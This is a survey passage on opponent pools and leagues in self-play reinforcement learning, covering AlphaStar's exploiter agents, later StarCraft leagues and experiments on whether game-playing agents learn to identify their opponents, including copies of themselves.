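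| Opponents in training | Humanoid wins | Humanoid losses | Ant wins | Ant losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest only (δ = 1) | 25% | 53% | 34% | 41% |
| Newest fifth of history (δ = 0.8) | 40% | 40% | 36% | 42% |
| Newest half (δ = 0.5) | 63% | 17% | 36% | 41% |
| Whole history (δ = 0) | 35% | 54% | 50% | 32% |

The humanoid did much better with opponents drawn from the newest half of the history than with any other setting, and the agent trained this way beat the latest-only agent by 59% to 13%. Drawing from the whole history lost most of that gain. For the ant, only the whole history made a clear difference. Bansal and colleagues suggest that an untrained ant is still a decent opponent in a small ring, whereas an untrained humanoid can't stand up and loses within a few steps. The results support using a pool, but the best age limit depends on how useful the oldest versions are as opponents.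 Each setting produced only one agent per body, so some of the differences may be due to luck in training.

They found that a long run could also overfit an agent to its particular opponent. To counter this, they trained three policies at once, each playing against the others and their past versions. The best of the three humanoids did significantly better than the best of three trained by ordinary self-play. For ants, the two methods performed about equally.

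### What a pool of ancestors hides

Under OpenAI Five's rule, the learner plays its current self in 80% of games and saved earlier versions in the other 20%. This does very little to hide the opponent's identity, since a policy that always treats its opponent as its current self will be right that often without observing anything. A larger pool doesn't change that, because the extra snapshots only share the remaining 20%.

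AlphaGo's rule almost never pairs the learner with an exact copy of itself, but every opponent is one of its ancestors. A recent ancestor has nearly the same weights and plays nearly the same moves, so it is hard to distinguish from a copy. In the earlier rock-paper-scissors example, an observer needed about 51 rounds to distinguish a copy that plays rock half the time from an opponent that plays all three moves equally. If the opponent were instead an ancestor that plays rock 45% of the time, the observer would need about 600 rounds to be equally confident.

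Because of this similarity, the learner may not need to pick out the copy. A habit that relies on the opponent playing like the learner should work almost as well against a recent ancestor, so training does little to discourage it. This may be why the Toribash agent's strategy still depended on an opponent that copied its actions, even after its designers added older versions to the pool. With a pool of ancestors, the learner may be unable to tell whether it faces its exact current self, but it can still learn to expect a very similar opponent.

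Other kinds of variety may do more to hide from an agent that it is playing itself. In OpenAI Five's training games, each side got a random team of heroes, the characters that players control, and the items they bought varied too. The current policy could therefore look quite different from one game to the next, and a past version with the learner's heroes might resemble the learner more than a current copy with different heroes did. But the network had a memory, so it could still gather evidence about its opponent's habits during a game.

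Hernandez and colleagues note that a self-play program selects the policies for each game, so it could also give the learner a label identifying them, and the learner would not have to work this out itself. They suggest this because methods for learning several tasks at once can use such labels.

Another way to make the copy rarer is to train several agents side by side. In *Efficient Competitive Self-Play Policy Optimization*, Zhong, Zhou and Peng (2020) trained populations of two, four and six agents, each a pair of policies, one for each side of the game. Before each round of training, every policy played all the opposing policies in the population. It then trained against the one that did best against it. Zhong and colleagues counted how often that opponent was the other half of the same agent.

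| Agents in the population | Soccer | Gomoku | Share under a random draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.498 | 0.506 | 0.500 |
| 4 | 0.253 | 0.231 | 0.250 |
| 6 | 0.165 | 0.155 | 0.167 |

The soccer game is played on a small grid, and Gomoku is five-in-a-row. The rule always picks the toughest opponent, but the shares are almost exactly what a random draw would give. An agent's own other half was therefore about as likely to be its toughest opponent as any other agent's half was.

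The members of these populations were learning at the same time, so none was a saved earlier version of another. The two halves of an agent also had their own weights, so "self" here means a regular training partner rather than an exact copy. The table shows how much a larger population alone can reduce how often an agent meets itself in this sense. Even with six agents, the learner trains against its own partner in about one round in six.

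### What old opponents cost

Games against old versions take time away from games against current ones. Zhong and colleagues compared agents trained only against random past versions with agents trained only against the latest version. When the two groups played each other, the agents trained on past versions won 38% of the soccer games and 46% of the Gomoku games, counting a draw as half a win. They attributed these agents' slow learning in soccer to the many games against weak opponents.

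In ant sumo the figure was 49%, too close to even to show a difference. This fits poorly with the earlier ant experiment, where the agent trained on its whole history beat the latest-only agent by 51% to 29%. The results may differ because Zhong and colleagues started their ants from imitations of trained wrestlers, which left less to learn and meant the earliest opponents were already competent.

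Shmakov and colleagues tested opponent pools in Tron and got no clear answer on whether they help, in an analysis they called preliminary. When they updated the saved opponent at a 50% win rate, the agent with a pool of four versions ranked above plain self-play, and the one with a pool of 16 ranked below it. With updates at 80%, the order was reversed. The agents that did best had trained only against a simple hand-written opponent.

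Patwa (2026) ran a more controlled comparison in *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2*, using a card game in which four players race to get rid of their cards. In one run, the current policy played all four seats. In another, the learner's opponents were a mixture of the current policy and up to 20 saved earlier versions of it. In a third, the only opponent was a hand-written program called Smart. Patwa then tested each agent in 1,000 games against three copies of each of three programs, so an agent as strong as its opponents would win 25%.

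| Opponents in training | Wins against Random | Wins against Greedy | Wins against Smart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current policy | 90.1% | 64.8% | 43.5% |
| Checkpoints | 88.7% | 61.6% | 40.6% |
| Smart only | 83.9% | 55.4% | 37.8% |

Current-policy self-play won all three comparisons, and it did better against Smart than the agent trained only against Smart. Patwa's explanation is that a current opponent exposes mistakes the learner is still making. An old checkpoint makes mistakes the learner can already exploit, so part of the training teaches it what it already knows.

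The gaps between the current policy and the checkpoints are small, and with 1,000 test games per figure, chance could easily produce any one of the three gaps. But a second learning algorithm gave the same order, with gaps of 3.7 to 6.1 percentage points, so luck in the test games is a less likely explanation. Luck in training is harder to rule out because each figure comes from a single run.

The set-up may also have favoured training with the current policy in all four seats. In that case the learner trained on decisions from every seat, whereas seats played by checkpoints supplied no training data. Both runs had the same number of games, so the checkpoint learner probably had fewer decisions to learn from, which could explain some of the gap.

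Patwa adds that the training budget was limited and that a varied pool might make the agent more robust over a longer run. Each run lasted 320,000 games and took 7 to 13 hours on a laptop. AlphaStar's designers, who had far more computing power, compared self-play and pools in 2019.

Some evidence suggests that old opponents become more useful later in training. In *ShuttleArena*, Ding (2026) trained agents to play badminton rallies in a physics simulator. For the first 3 million steps, the opponents came from a pool of six checkpoints weighted towards recent ones, plus a hand-written player in 5% of rallies. Progress levelled off at about that point, and Ding suspected that the agent had overfitted to the narrow style of its newest opponents.

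Ding therefore tried a broader mixture. Older checkpoints supplied 70% of opponents, and the later of these were still more likely to be chosen. Recent checkpoints supplied 15%, the newest one 5% and hand-written players 10%. Across five random seeds, the average rating of agents that stayed with recent opponents flattened around 3 million steps, while the average with the broader mixture kept rising until 5 or 6 million. Individual seeds varied, so the benefit is clearer in the average than in any single run. The broader mixture also doubled the share of hand-written players, which may have contributed to the improvement.

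The two 2026 results are compatible if a learner improves faster against current opponents at first and benefits from older ones once progress stalls. They also measure different kinds of strength. Patwa tested against hand-written programs unrelated to the learner, whereas Ding's ratings come from matches among saved checkpoints. A learner that has practised against its earlier versions should do well in such matches, whether or not that practice helps it against unrelated opponents.

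## 2019: the AlphaStar league and its exploiter agents

A pool of saved snapshots holds only strategies the learner has already used. If the learner has a weakness that none of its earlier versions could exploit, games against those versions won't expose it. For AlphaStar, DeepMind trained extra agents to look for such weaknesses and added them to the pool.

StarCraft II is a real-time war game in which two players gather resources, construct buildings and raise armies. Each player commands one of three races (Terran, Protoss or Zerg), each with its own units and buildings. Players see only the parts of the map near their own units, so they have to send scouts to find out what the opponent is doing. No army beats every other, and strategies beat one another in cycles, as in rock-paper-scissors.

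DeepMind's blog post *AlphaStar* (2019) reports that even fictitious self-play, which trains against all past policies equally, failed to produce strong agents. It compares the team's solution to the way a player who wants to improve may ask a friend to play one awkward strategy again and again. The friend is trying only to expose the player's flaws, not to become good against everyone.

### The members of the league

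*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals et al., 2019) describes a league of twelve agents that trained at the same time. Each race had one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters. DeepMind wanted the main agents to be strong against everyone, while the exploiters only had to find weaknesses. All twelve started from networks that had learned to imitate human players from 971,000 recorded games. During training, DeepMind added frozen copies of the agents to the pool.

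A main agent divides its games as follows.

- It spends 35% on self-play, against the latest versions of the main agents.
- It spends 50% on past players from the whole league, exploiters included, with a preference for those it finds hard to beat.
- It spends 15% on past main exploiters and on old main agents that it can no longer beat. When there are no such opponents, these games become self-play too, which raises the self-play share to 50%.

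A main exploiter plays only against main agents. At first it loses nearly every game, which gives it little to learn from. So while its chance of winning is below 20%, it plays half its games against earlier versions of the main agents. A league exploiter plays against all past players and looks for a strategy that none of the league's players can beat, even one that would be easy to beat once known.

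| Role | When it adds a frozen copy to the pool | Does it then start again from the imitation network? |
|---|---|---|
| Main agent | Every 2 billion steps | Never |
| Main exploiter | On beating all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | Always |
| League exploiter | On beating every player in the league in over 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps | With a 25% chance |

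Each agent trained on about 50,000 steps a second, so 2 billion steps took about 11 hours. A main exploiter therefore had less than a day to find a weakness before it restarted. Vinyals and colleagues used these restarts to keep the exploiters' strategies varied.

The exploiters turned out very different from the main agents. Vinyals and colleagues counted the cycles of three players in which each beat the next at least 70% of the time. About 3 million cycles included an exploiter, and only about 200 consisted entirely of main agents. Among main agents, newer versions consistently beat older ones.

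### Choosing opponents by win rate

Most of a large pool soon becomes too easy. Fictitious self-play wastes many games on old players that the learner beats almost every time. Vinyals and colleagues replaced the equal draw with prioritised fictitious self-play, in which the chance of drawing an opponent depends on how often the learner beats it. The probability of drawing opponent B is

f(x_B) / Σ f(x_C), summed over every candidate C in the pool

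where x_B is the learner's probability of beating B, and f is a function that turns win rates into weights. They used two such functions.

- f(x) = (1 − x)^p favours the hardest opponents, more strongly the larger p is. This is the default.
- f(x) = x(1 − x) favours opponents near the learner's own level. Main exploiters use it, as do main agents that are struggling.

The table below gives the resulting shares for a pool of four opponents, rounded to the nearest per cent.

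| Opponent | Learner's win rate | Equal draw | (1 − x) | (1 − x)² | x(1 − x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early snapshot | 100% | 25% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Later snapshot | 80% | 25% | 13% | 4% | 32% |
| Newest snapshot | 50% | 25% | 31% | 23% | 50% |
| Exploiter | 10% | 25% | 56% | 74% | 18% |

With p = 2, for instance, the exploiter's weight is 0.9² = 0.81. The four weights add up to 0 + 0.04 + 0.25 + 0.81 = 1.10, so the exploiter's share is 0.81 / 1.10, or 74%.

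The effect is larger in a big pool. Suppose the learner beats 99 players 95% of the time and a single exploiter 10% of the time. With an equal draw, it meets the exploiter in 1% of games and could win 94% overall without improving against it. With p = 2, it meets the exploiter in about 77% of games until it improves, so it has to learn to beat every opponent. The method is still in use. *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* recommends it for avoiding opponents that are too weak or too strong to learn from.

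The choice of weights also affects how easily a learner could identify its copy from match results. The function x(1 − x) is highest at a win rate of 50%, which is what a learner scores against its copy, so the learner also faces other opponents that it beats about half the time. The default weighting favours opponents that beat the learner, so an even score would stand out more. AlphaStar couldn't use win rates directly to identify a copy, because its memory covered only the current game.

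### What self-play, old versions and exploiters each contributed

Vinyals and colleagues tested parts of the league in a simplified setup, with one map and only Protoss-against-Protoss games. Each run lasted 10 billion steps, about a twentieth of the full training. For the first comparison, they trained only main agents and varied the opponents.

The AlphaStar team measured strength with an Elo rating, in which a larger lead means a higher expected win rate. The test opponents included 40 early players from the full league and agents trained to follow 17 particular strategies. The team measured forgetting by the learner's lowest win rate against any of its past versions, averaged over training.

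| Opponents in training | Elo | Lowest win rate against a past version |
|---|---|---|
| Past versions, drawn equally | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past versions, prioritised | 1,273 | 70% |
| Current self only | 1,519 | 46% |
| Half current self, half prioritised past versions | 1,540 | 71% |

Removing the current self from the mixture lowered the Elo rating by 267 points. Removing the past versions lowered it by only 21 points, a difference of at most a few wins per hundred games. But it also cut the learner's lowest win rate against any past version from 71% to 46%, so some past version typically beat the learner more often than not. An Elo rating can hide such a weakness because losing to one opponent among many hardly changes the average.

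The results match Patwa's finding in the card game Big 2 that a learner improves faster against its current self than against old checkpoints. The simplest way to stop an agent from training against its copy is to leave the copy out, but in this experiment that reduced performance far more than any other change to the mixture.

However, the learner may not need a copy of itself. In a single-race experiment with one main agent, the copy is the only opponent at the learner's current level, so the experiment can't show whether another equally strong agent would work as well. If it would, a designer could replace the copy with separately trained agents without weakening the learner much, but would have to train those agents too. The runs were also short, and learners that faced only past versions might have caught up later.

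A second comparison added exploiters to the mixture of current and past selves. It used Elo and relative population performance, which is one league's expected win rate against another when both play their Nash equilibrium mixtures of agents. A higher relative population performance means that a league is harder to exploit.

| League | Elo of the main agent | Relative population performance |
|---|---|---|
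| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
| With main and league exploiters | 1,824 | 62% |

The exploiters added 284 points, more than ten times what past versions added to pure self-play. This is good evidence that opponents trained to find weaknesses help more than old copies of the learner. It is less clear that they are the best use of a fixed computing budget, because each exploiter also has to be trained and the larger leagues probably used more computation.

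In the full league, each of the twelve learners trained for 44 days on 32 of Google's third-generation AI chips, called TPUs. Together they used 384 chips for a total of about 16,900 chip-days. Nine of the twelve learners were exploiters, so three quarters of the chips trained opponents for the agents that DeepMind wanted. Each learner also played 16,000 games at a time on ordinary processors. By the end, the league had created almost 900 players.

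The three main agents reached Grandmaster, the top level on the game's official server, and ranked above 99.8% of rated human players. Vinyals and colleagues also found little sign of cycling. They calculated the least exploitable mixture of all the players so far, and most of the weight went to recent ones.

### What AlphaStar could tell about its opponent

AlphaStar's policy received its observations since the start of the game, its own earlier actions and, in some games, a strategy to follow. None of these inputs identified the opponent. But a game lasted about ten minutes and involved thousands of actions, and the network's memory covered all of it, so the policy could have gathered much evidence about its opponent's habits.

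The opponent's race was a much quicker clue. The 35% of games that were self-play included games between main agents of different races, and a Protoss agent facing a Zerg army is not facing its copy. DI-engine's *Source code for ding.league.starcraft_player*, an open-source version of the league's rules written outside DeepMind, picks one of the main agents for each self-play game. If each of the three is equally likely to be picked, a main agent meets its exact copy in about 12% of all its games.

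If the three races are also about equally common among past opponents, a third of all games are between players of the same race. The current copy can appear only in those games, and in them the chance that it is the opponent is again about 35%.

AlphaStar's assigned strategies may have done more than its opponent pool to keep an agent from recognising a copy of itself. In many training games, a main agent earned extra reward for following a strategy taken from a recorded human game, including the order of the first 20 buildings and units. Like the random heroes in OpenAI Five's training games, these strategies could make two copies play quite differently.

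Every agent in the league was penalised for departing from the imitation network's behaviour, so even exploiters that had never been versions of the main agent probably shared some of its habits. This would make it harder for the learner to tell a copy of itself from the rest of the league, but it would also let the learner rely on its opponents resembling it.

During training, a value function estimated the agent's chance of winning, and the algorithm used these estimates to judge which actions had gone better than expected. Vinyals and colleagues gave this function the opponent's observations as well as the agent's own. In a test against fixed opponents, agents trained this way won 82% of games on average, compared with 22% for agents whose value function received only their own observations.

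DeepMind needed the value function only during training, because it plays no part in choosing moves. Anything it learned about the opponent could shape the policy only through training, not as information supplied during a game. Designers can therefore use full knowledge of who is playing to train an agent without giving the agent a label for its opponent.

We can learn little about identification from AlphaStar's online matches. The server chose the opponents, AlphaStar had no information about who they were, and it played under anonymous accounts. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that these matches didn't measure how well people could exploit AlphaStar by playing it repeatedly. They had to stop an earlier round after 50 games because AlphaStar's anonymity had broken down, and they used several accounts for the final round.

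### Smaller leagues for StarCraft

In *TStarBot-X*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2020) tried to reproduce the league with far less computing power. They trained only Zerg agents on one map, and their system generated games at about 1/73 of AlphaStar's rate. In several attempts, the main agent settled on one of two early attacks within days, and the rest of the league showed little variety either.

Restarting the exploiters was part of the problem. An AlphaStar exploiter could restart from the imitation network and catch up with the main agent in about a day. On Han and colleagues' smaller system, the same number of steps would have taken more than ten days. When they gave exploiters fewer steps, these stayed too weak to threaten the main agent, which never restarted.

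They introduced several new kinds of exploiter to deal with this. Specific exploiters start from imitation networks given extra training on one style of human play, such as an early attack with worker units. Adaptive evolutionary exploiters continue from the earlier exploiter whose win rate against the main agent is closest to 50%, among those that win 20 to 50% of their games against it. If none does, they start again from an imitation network.

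The main agent played 25% of its games against itself, 60% against prioritised past players and 15% against forgotten main agents. In week-long comparisons with a small copy of AlphaStar's league, the new exploiters made the main agents clearly stronger but improved the league as a whole only slightly.

The final run used 144 graphics processors for 57 days and produced 583 agents, of which 452 were exploiters. Its main agents won 35 of 36 games against players ranked Master or Grandmaster. The league was only partly responsible for this result, because Han and colleagues also gave the main agent hand-written rules about when to make certain units, and later added a penalty that kept its opening play close to that of its previous snapshot.

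In another test of how it responded to different opponents, the main agent played 100 games against each. Against an opponent that used flying units called Mutalisks, it built large numbers of Hydralisks, which can shoot them down. Against hidden Lurkers, it built more Overseers, which can detect them. Against itself, it tended to build Roaches, Zerglings and Ravagers.

The agent played differently against its copy than against the exploiters. It could do this without recognising itself, or even noticing a resemblance, by reacting to the units in front of it regardless of who controlled them. Roaches, Zerglings and Ravagers may simply have been its default when nothing required a specific response. A better test would add a separately trained agent that makes the same units as the copy, and check whether the main agent plays differently against the two.

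*SCC* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2020) saves computation in a different way. In a method called agent branching, some exploiters start from the current main agent and then train toward a chosen human strategy. Exploiters rewarded only for winning had struggled to discover the reaper rush, an early attack. Branched exploiters learned to execute it well, and the main agent then learned to defend against it.

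A branched exploiter starts as an exact copy of the learner and gradually diverges from it. It can keep the learner's way of controlling units while adopting another plan, so it would match the learner on some cues and not on others. Wang and colleagues also found that the main agent's win rate against its own untargeted version ranged from 35% to 65%, depending on the target strategy it was given. An even win rate is therefore an unreliable sign of a copy when the two copies have different instructions.

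Their league had three main agents of the same race, which developed different styles. Two of them started from the same imitation network but joined the league 15 days apart. So a league can supply opponents that share the learner's race and are near its current strength without being copies of it, although Wang and colleagues didn't compare them with exact copies as training partners. The final agents beat two professional champions by two games to none. The fairness of those matches is disputed. Wang and colleagues say that processing delays limited how fast the agents could act, and that their speed was comparable to that of top players. The designers of a later StarCraft system object that the agents had no explicit speed limit and acted far faster than humans.

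### A league that trains its agents to read their opponents

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2023) introduced ROA-Star in *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*. They first retrained AlphaStar's league on their own hardware for ten days, and its exploiters gradually stopped finding weaknesses in the main agent. Vinyals and colleagues had also seen their main exploiters get worse, and took this as a sign that the main agents were becoming robust. Their main agents also improved against strategies kept out of the league, which supported this interpretation.

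Huang and colleagues point out that AlphaStar still lost some of its online matches easily to an unusual early attack called the Cannon Rush. Both accounts can be right, since the main agents became harder to exploit in general, but exploiters that had to search the whole game from scratch missed some of the remaining weaknesses.

ROA-Star gives most exploiters a particular strategy to work on. Half of exploiter restarts begin from the imitation network and aim at a strategy that the main agent executes badly. Another 30% begin from the current main agent and refine one of its most successful strategies. The other 20% work as in AlphaStar.

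The second change was deliberate opponent modelling. Huang and colleagues trained a separate network on human games to predict what a player couldn't see, such as the number of each enemy unit, the technologies under research and the location of key buildings. They froze this network's weights and gave its summary of the opponent's strategy to every agent in the league. Every 30 seconds, agents earned a reward if scouting had made the prediction more accurate.

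In a separate test of opponent modelling, researchers trained AlphaStar's league for five days with and without it, and played the main agents against four opponents with fixed strategies.

| Opponent's strategy | AlphaStar's method | With opponent modelling |
|---|---|---|
| Void Ray push | 54% | 60% |
| Hidden Dark Shrine | 50% | 56% |
| Stalkers with an early Twilight Council | 22% | 52% |
| Disruptor push | 48% | 58% |

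Most of the benefit comes from the third row. The agent without opponent modelling lost badly to one strategy, while the agent with opponent modelling changed its early buildings in time to counter it.

Huang and colleagues also played 150 games against each of four opponents, recorded the state of the agent's memory at 30 seconds, three minutes and six minutes, and plotted the results in two dimensions. The memory of their AlphaStar agent showed no obvious separation between the opponents at any of these times. ROA-Star's summaries overlapped at three minutes but formed distinct groups by six minutes.

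This is the most direct evidence on whether AlphaStar's kind of training teaches an agent to identify its opponents, and it suggests that a varied pool isn't enough. But a two-dimensional plot can leave out information that the full network contains. AlphaStar's memory also has to track the agent's own army and plans, which could obscure any information about the opponent in such a plot, whereas ROA-Star's summary contains only information about the opponent. Training a program to guess the opponent from AlphaStar's memory would be a stronger test.

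The complete ROA-Star system was much harder to beat than the AlphaStar league that Huang and colleagues had retrained. After ten days of training, they played each league's main agent against every player from both leagues. ROA-Star's won 84% of its games on average and 44% against its most difficult opponent, compared with 70% and 1% for AlphaStar's. ROA-Star's main agent trained for a total of 50 days on 64 graphics processors.

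Three professionals each played ROA-Star 20 times and could watch recordings between games, a kind of test that AlphaStar's online matches had left out. ROA-Star started ahead of all three. Its win rate fell as they learned its habits and adapted, but it finished about even, with 10, 12 and 10 wins.

ROA-Star's opponent modelling predicts what the opponent is doing, not who it is. Its summaries should be similar for two different agents with the same plan, but not for two copies with different plans. The modelling still gives the policy much of the evidence it would need to identify an opponent. This feature improved play, but it would make it harder to use a league to keep an agent from recognising its copy.

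### Leagues in other games since 2025

Smaller projects have adapted the league to other games. *Strategy Masking* (2025) uses one for the bluffing card game Coup. Every 50,000 games, the system saves a snapshot of the main learner, called a "champion", and trains a main exploiter from random weights for another 50,000 games. The learner plays against copies of itself and every agent in the league. Exploiters can start from random weights in Coup because the game is small, but in StarCraft they would be unlikely to find a workable strategy that way.

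*Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) draws the learner's opponents from its own past checkpoints 75% of the time. There are about 55 of these checkpoints by the end of training. The rest of the time, opponents come from 20 fixed policies unrelated to the learner. Four of these learned to drive fast laps while ignoring opponents, and the other sixteen are saved versions of four agents that trained together.

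The designers added the fixed policies because self-play opponents tend to race in similar ways. Such a pool exposes the learner to opponents that drive differently, which makes it riskier to assume that every opponent will drive as it does. The paper also reports that agents trained together learned to coordinate with one another, but that this coordination failed with other partners.

*Strategy Masking* and the racing system use leagues to make the learner robust. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) instead trains a poker agent to exploit weak players. The agent trains against a league of its strongest versions, a set of deliberately flawed players and a long history of its own checkpoints. A single hand reveals little about an opponent, so the network also receives a record of earlier hands in the same session. It can then learn how a particular opponent plays and adapt its strategy to exploit them.

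Unlike AlphaStar, whose memory ended with each game, an agent with a record of the whole session can accumulate the dozens of rounds of evidence needed in the rock-paper-scissors calculation. Its old checkpoints have the same kind of memory, so they can adapt to the agent while it adapts to them. *AlphaExploitem*'s varied pool therefore gives the agent a reason to work out which opponent it is facing, and practice at doing so, including against earlier versions of itself.

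## 2018 to 2023: trained agents that identify their opponents

An agent has a reason to work out whom it is facing only if the answer would change how it should play. Suppose it meets policy i of a pool in a share wᵢ of its games, and let J(π, i) be the average score of policy π against policy i. The value of knowing the opponent is then

V = Σ wᵢ · max J(π, i) − max Σ wᵢ · J(π, i)

The first term uses a separate best response to each member of the pool. The second uses the best single response to the whole pool, which can't depend on who the opponent is. V is never negative, because a player who knows the opponent can ignore that information. V is zero if the pool holds only one policy, and positive if no single response is best against every member.

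### What it is worth to know the opponent

One example uses two simple programs from the benchmark in *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues, 2023). RockBot always plays rock. R226Bot plays rock 20% of the time, paper 20% and scissors 60%. The table shows the average score per round for each move when the two opponents are equally likely.

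| Response | Against RockBot | Against R226Bot | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Paper | 1 | −0.4 | 0.3 |
| Scissors | −1 | 0 | −0.5 |

A player who knows the opponent plays paper against RockBot and rock against R226Bot, averaging 0.7 points a round. The best single response to both bots is paper, which averages 0.3. Knowing the opponent therefore adds 0.4 points a round, or 400 points over a 1,000-round match.

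If the second program played rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, paper would be the best response to both programs. An agent could still easily tell them apart, but doing so would not improve its play.

As with fictitious play, exploitability limits how much an agent can gain by recognising its opponent, so in a symmetric zero-sum game V can't exceed the average exploitability of the pool's members. If every member plays an equilibrium policy, V is zero, because no policy can beat any of them on average. Two equilibrium players may have recognisably different styles in a large game, but an opponent gains nothing by knowing which of them it faces.

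In a symmetric zero-sum game, a policy always averages zero against an exact copy of itself, because both sides have the same expected score and the two scores add up to zero. If the agent and its copy recognise each other, neither gains an advantage. Recognition can still help against a frozen copy that doesn't respond in kind. It can also help briefly during training, when the learning algorithm adjusts the agent as though its opponent were fixed. In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, two copies that recognise each other can both do better.

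### How quickly play reveals the opponent

The earlier rock-paper-scissors calculation is a standard application of Bayes' rule and extends to other games and pools. The figures below are not measurements from a real league.

Let s be the share of games in which the opponent is the copy. Before the first move, the natural logarithm of the odds that the opponent is the copy is ln(s / (1 − s)). Each observed move then adds ln(p / q), where p is the probability that the copy would make that move and q is the probability that the other opponent would. If the opponent really is the copy, the average gain per move is

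D = Σ p(a) · ln(p(a) / q(a)), summed over the possible moves a

This quantity is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies, measured in nats. Reaching odds of 99 to 1 takes about

n = [ln 99 + ln((1 − s) / s)] / D

moves. AlphaStar's main agents spent 35% of their games on self-play, and the league ended with almost 900 players, so the table uses shares of 35% and 1 in 900.

| D per move | Moves needed if the copy's share is 35% | Moves needed if it is 1 in 900 |
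|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 11 |
| 0.1 | 52 | 114 |
| 0.01 | 521 | 1,140 |
| 0.001 | 5,214 | 11,396 |

Making the copy about 300 times rarer slightly more than doubles the number of moves needed to identify it, while reducing D to a tenth multiplies that number by ten. Opponents that play very differently from the copy therefore barely delay identification, but near-copies can delay it past the end of the game.

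The same holds within a single pool. Suppose 900 equally likely opponents consist of the copy, nine near-copies with a D of 0.01 and 890 strangers with a D of 1. Ruling out the strangers takes about a dozen moves. Separating the copy from the near-copies takes about 680, and would take about as long without the strangers in the pool.

These figures assume that the observer knows both policies and sees and remembers every move. A learner can run its own policy to predict a copy, but it has to learn the other opponents' habits from experience. Many moves in real games are forced or obvious, so D is close to zero for most of the game and larger at a few moments.

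Identification usually takes longer when the opponent's moves are hidden. In the earlier example, the copy played rock half the time and the alternative played all three moves equally, which gave a D of 0.059. Suppose the observer sees only whether it won the round. If it plays paper, it wins only when the opponent plays rock. The two policies differ only in how often they play rock, so the observer loses no information. If it plays rock instead, D falls to 0.016 and identification takes more than three times as long. An agent with a partial view can therefore identify its opponent faster by choosing moves whose results better distinguish the possible policies.

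A policy without memory can't accumulate evidence across moves. If it receives only the latest move as input and D is 0.1, that move typically raises the probability that it is facing the copy from 35% to about 37%. At the next move, the probability starts from 35% again.

### Identification as a by-product of winning

In 2022, Liu and colleagues tested whether a trained network makes inferences like these. Their method, Simplex-NeuPL, stores up to eight policies in one neural network. An extra input gives the probability of meeting each policy, and the network learns to play well against that mixture. In some training games an equilibrium solver supplies the mixture, as in response oracles, and in others it is random. The network receives the probabilities but has to work out which opponent it has met.

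One test game was goofspiel with five point cards. The point cards appear in descending order of value, and each player bids for them with five bidding cards, each used once. Players learn who won each point card but never see what the opponent bid.

The first policy in the population bids at random. The second bids its highest card for the most valuable point card, its next highest for the next, and so on. The third is the best reply to the second, giving up the most valuable point card and winning all the others.

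The game is small enough to calculate the exact probability that each candidate is the opponent. For each candidate, Liu and colleagues considered every order in which it could have played its cards (up to 120) and added up the probabilities of those that fitted the wins and losses so far. They then used Bayes' rule to turn these totals into a probability for each candidate.

To find out what the playing network had inferred, they attached a readout, a small extra network that guesses the opponent from the player's internal representation of the game. They trained the readout to guess well but blocked its training signal from reaching the player. Any information the readout found therefore came from the player learning to win, not from training it to identify opponents.

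The readout's probabilities closely followed the exact calculation. Before the first bid, they matched the mixture that the network had received. As the game went on, the probability of the true opponent rose at nearly the same rate as in the exact calculation. When the network received equal probabilities for all opponents instead of the true mixture, the readout was less accurate at first but soon caught up.

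This is strong evidence that training against a varied pool can teach an agent to identify its opponents. It fits the 2017 suggestion, which nobody had tested directly, that response-oracle policies had learned to adapt to opponents during a game. It also shows that a readout can recover information that might not be visible in a two-dimensional plot like the one of AlphaStar's memory.

Identifying an opponent doesn't always help. In goofspiel, the policy given equal probabilities scored clearly worse than the one given the true mixture, and only about as well as the equilibrium mixture of the population. Every bid in goofspiel affects the result, so an agent loses points while it is still identifying its opponent.

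In running-with-scissors, by contrast, the policy that received equal probabilities did much better than the equilibrium mixture. Two players collect rock, paper and scissors on a grid and compare their collections when they meet. Each player sees only a four-by-four area in front of it, but a game can last 500 steps, which leaves time to observe the opponent before committing to a collection. Liu and colleagues gave this agent a recurrent memory and found it critically important, since a single view reveals little about the opponent. The goofspiel network needed no memory because its input already contained the history of the game.

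They then tested the running-with-scissors agent against policies from a second population, which had started from the same initial policy but trained separately. Early in a game, the readout gave most weight to the familiar policies that behaved most like the new opponent. It became less reliable later, when only a few games were still running.

The readout's only options were known policies, so it classified each unfamiliar opponent in terms of the most similar ones. If "myself" had been an option, a separately trained agent with a similar style might well have received that label. A correct "myself" label would therefore show that the agent had detected a resemblance, but not that it had recognised itself.

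All eight policies share the player's own network weights and differ only in the mixture they receive as input, so in a sense the network always plays against itself. Simplex-NeuPL demonstrates opponent identification, but the readout's options are eight numbered policies, and the experiment doesn't test whether the network treats any of them as itself.

### An agent trained to name its opponent

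Lanctot and colleagues made identifying the opponent an explicit part of training in their 2023 benchmark. Its 43 opponents come from rock-paper-scissors programming competitions in the early 2000s. Some play fixed patterns, while others try to predict their opponent's next move. Every match lasts 1,000 rounds.

Lanctot and colleagues estimated how exploitable the programs are by training several learners against each one separately and keeping the best result for each program. These results averaged 420 points per match, so a player that knew its opponent in advance could average at least that much. A player choosing moves at random would score about zero.

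Greenberg, the program that won the second competition, averages 288 points against the whole group without being told which opponent it faces. It gets more than two thirds of the specialists' score by adapting during the match. The comparison is rough, since the specialists may have missed some of their opponents' weaknesses.

The programs are predictable enough to make this possible. Lanctot and colleagues trained a network on games among 30 of them, without telling it which was which. It predicted the next move correctly 69% of the time, compared with a third for random guessing. Its accuracy was 58% when it predicted the moves of 13 programs left out of training as they played familiar ones, and 67% when it predicted familiar programs playing against those 13.

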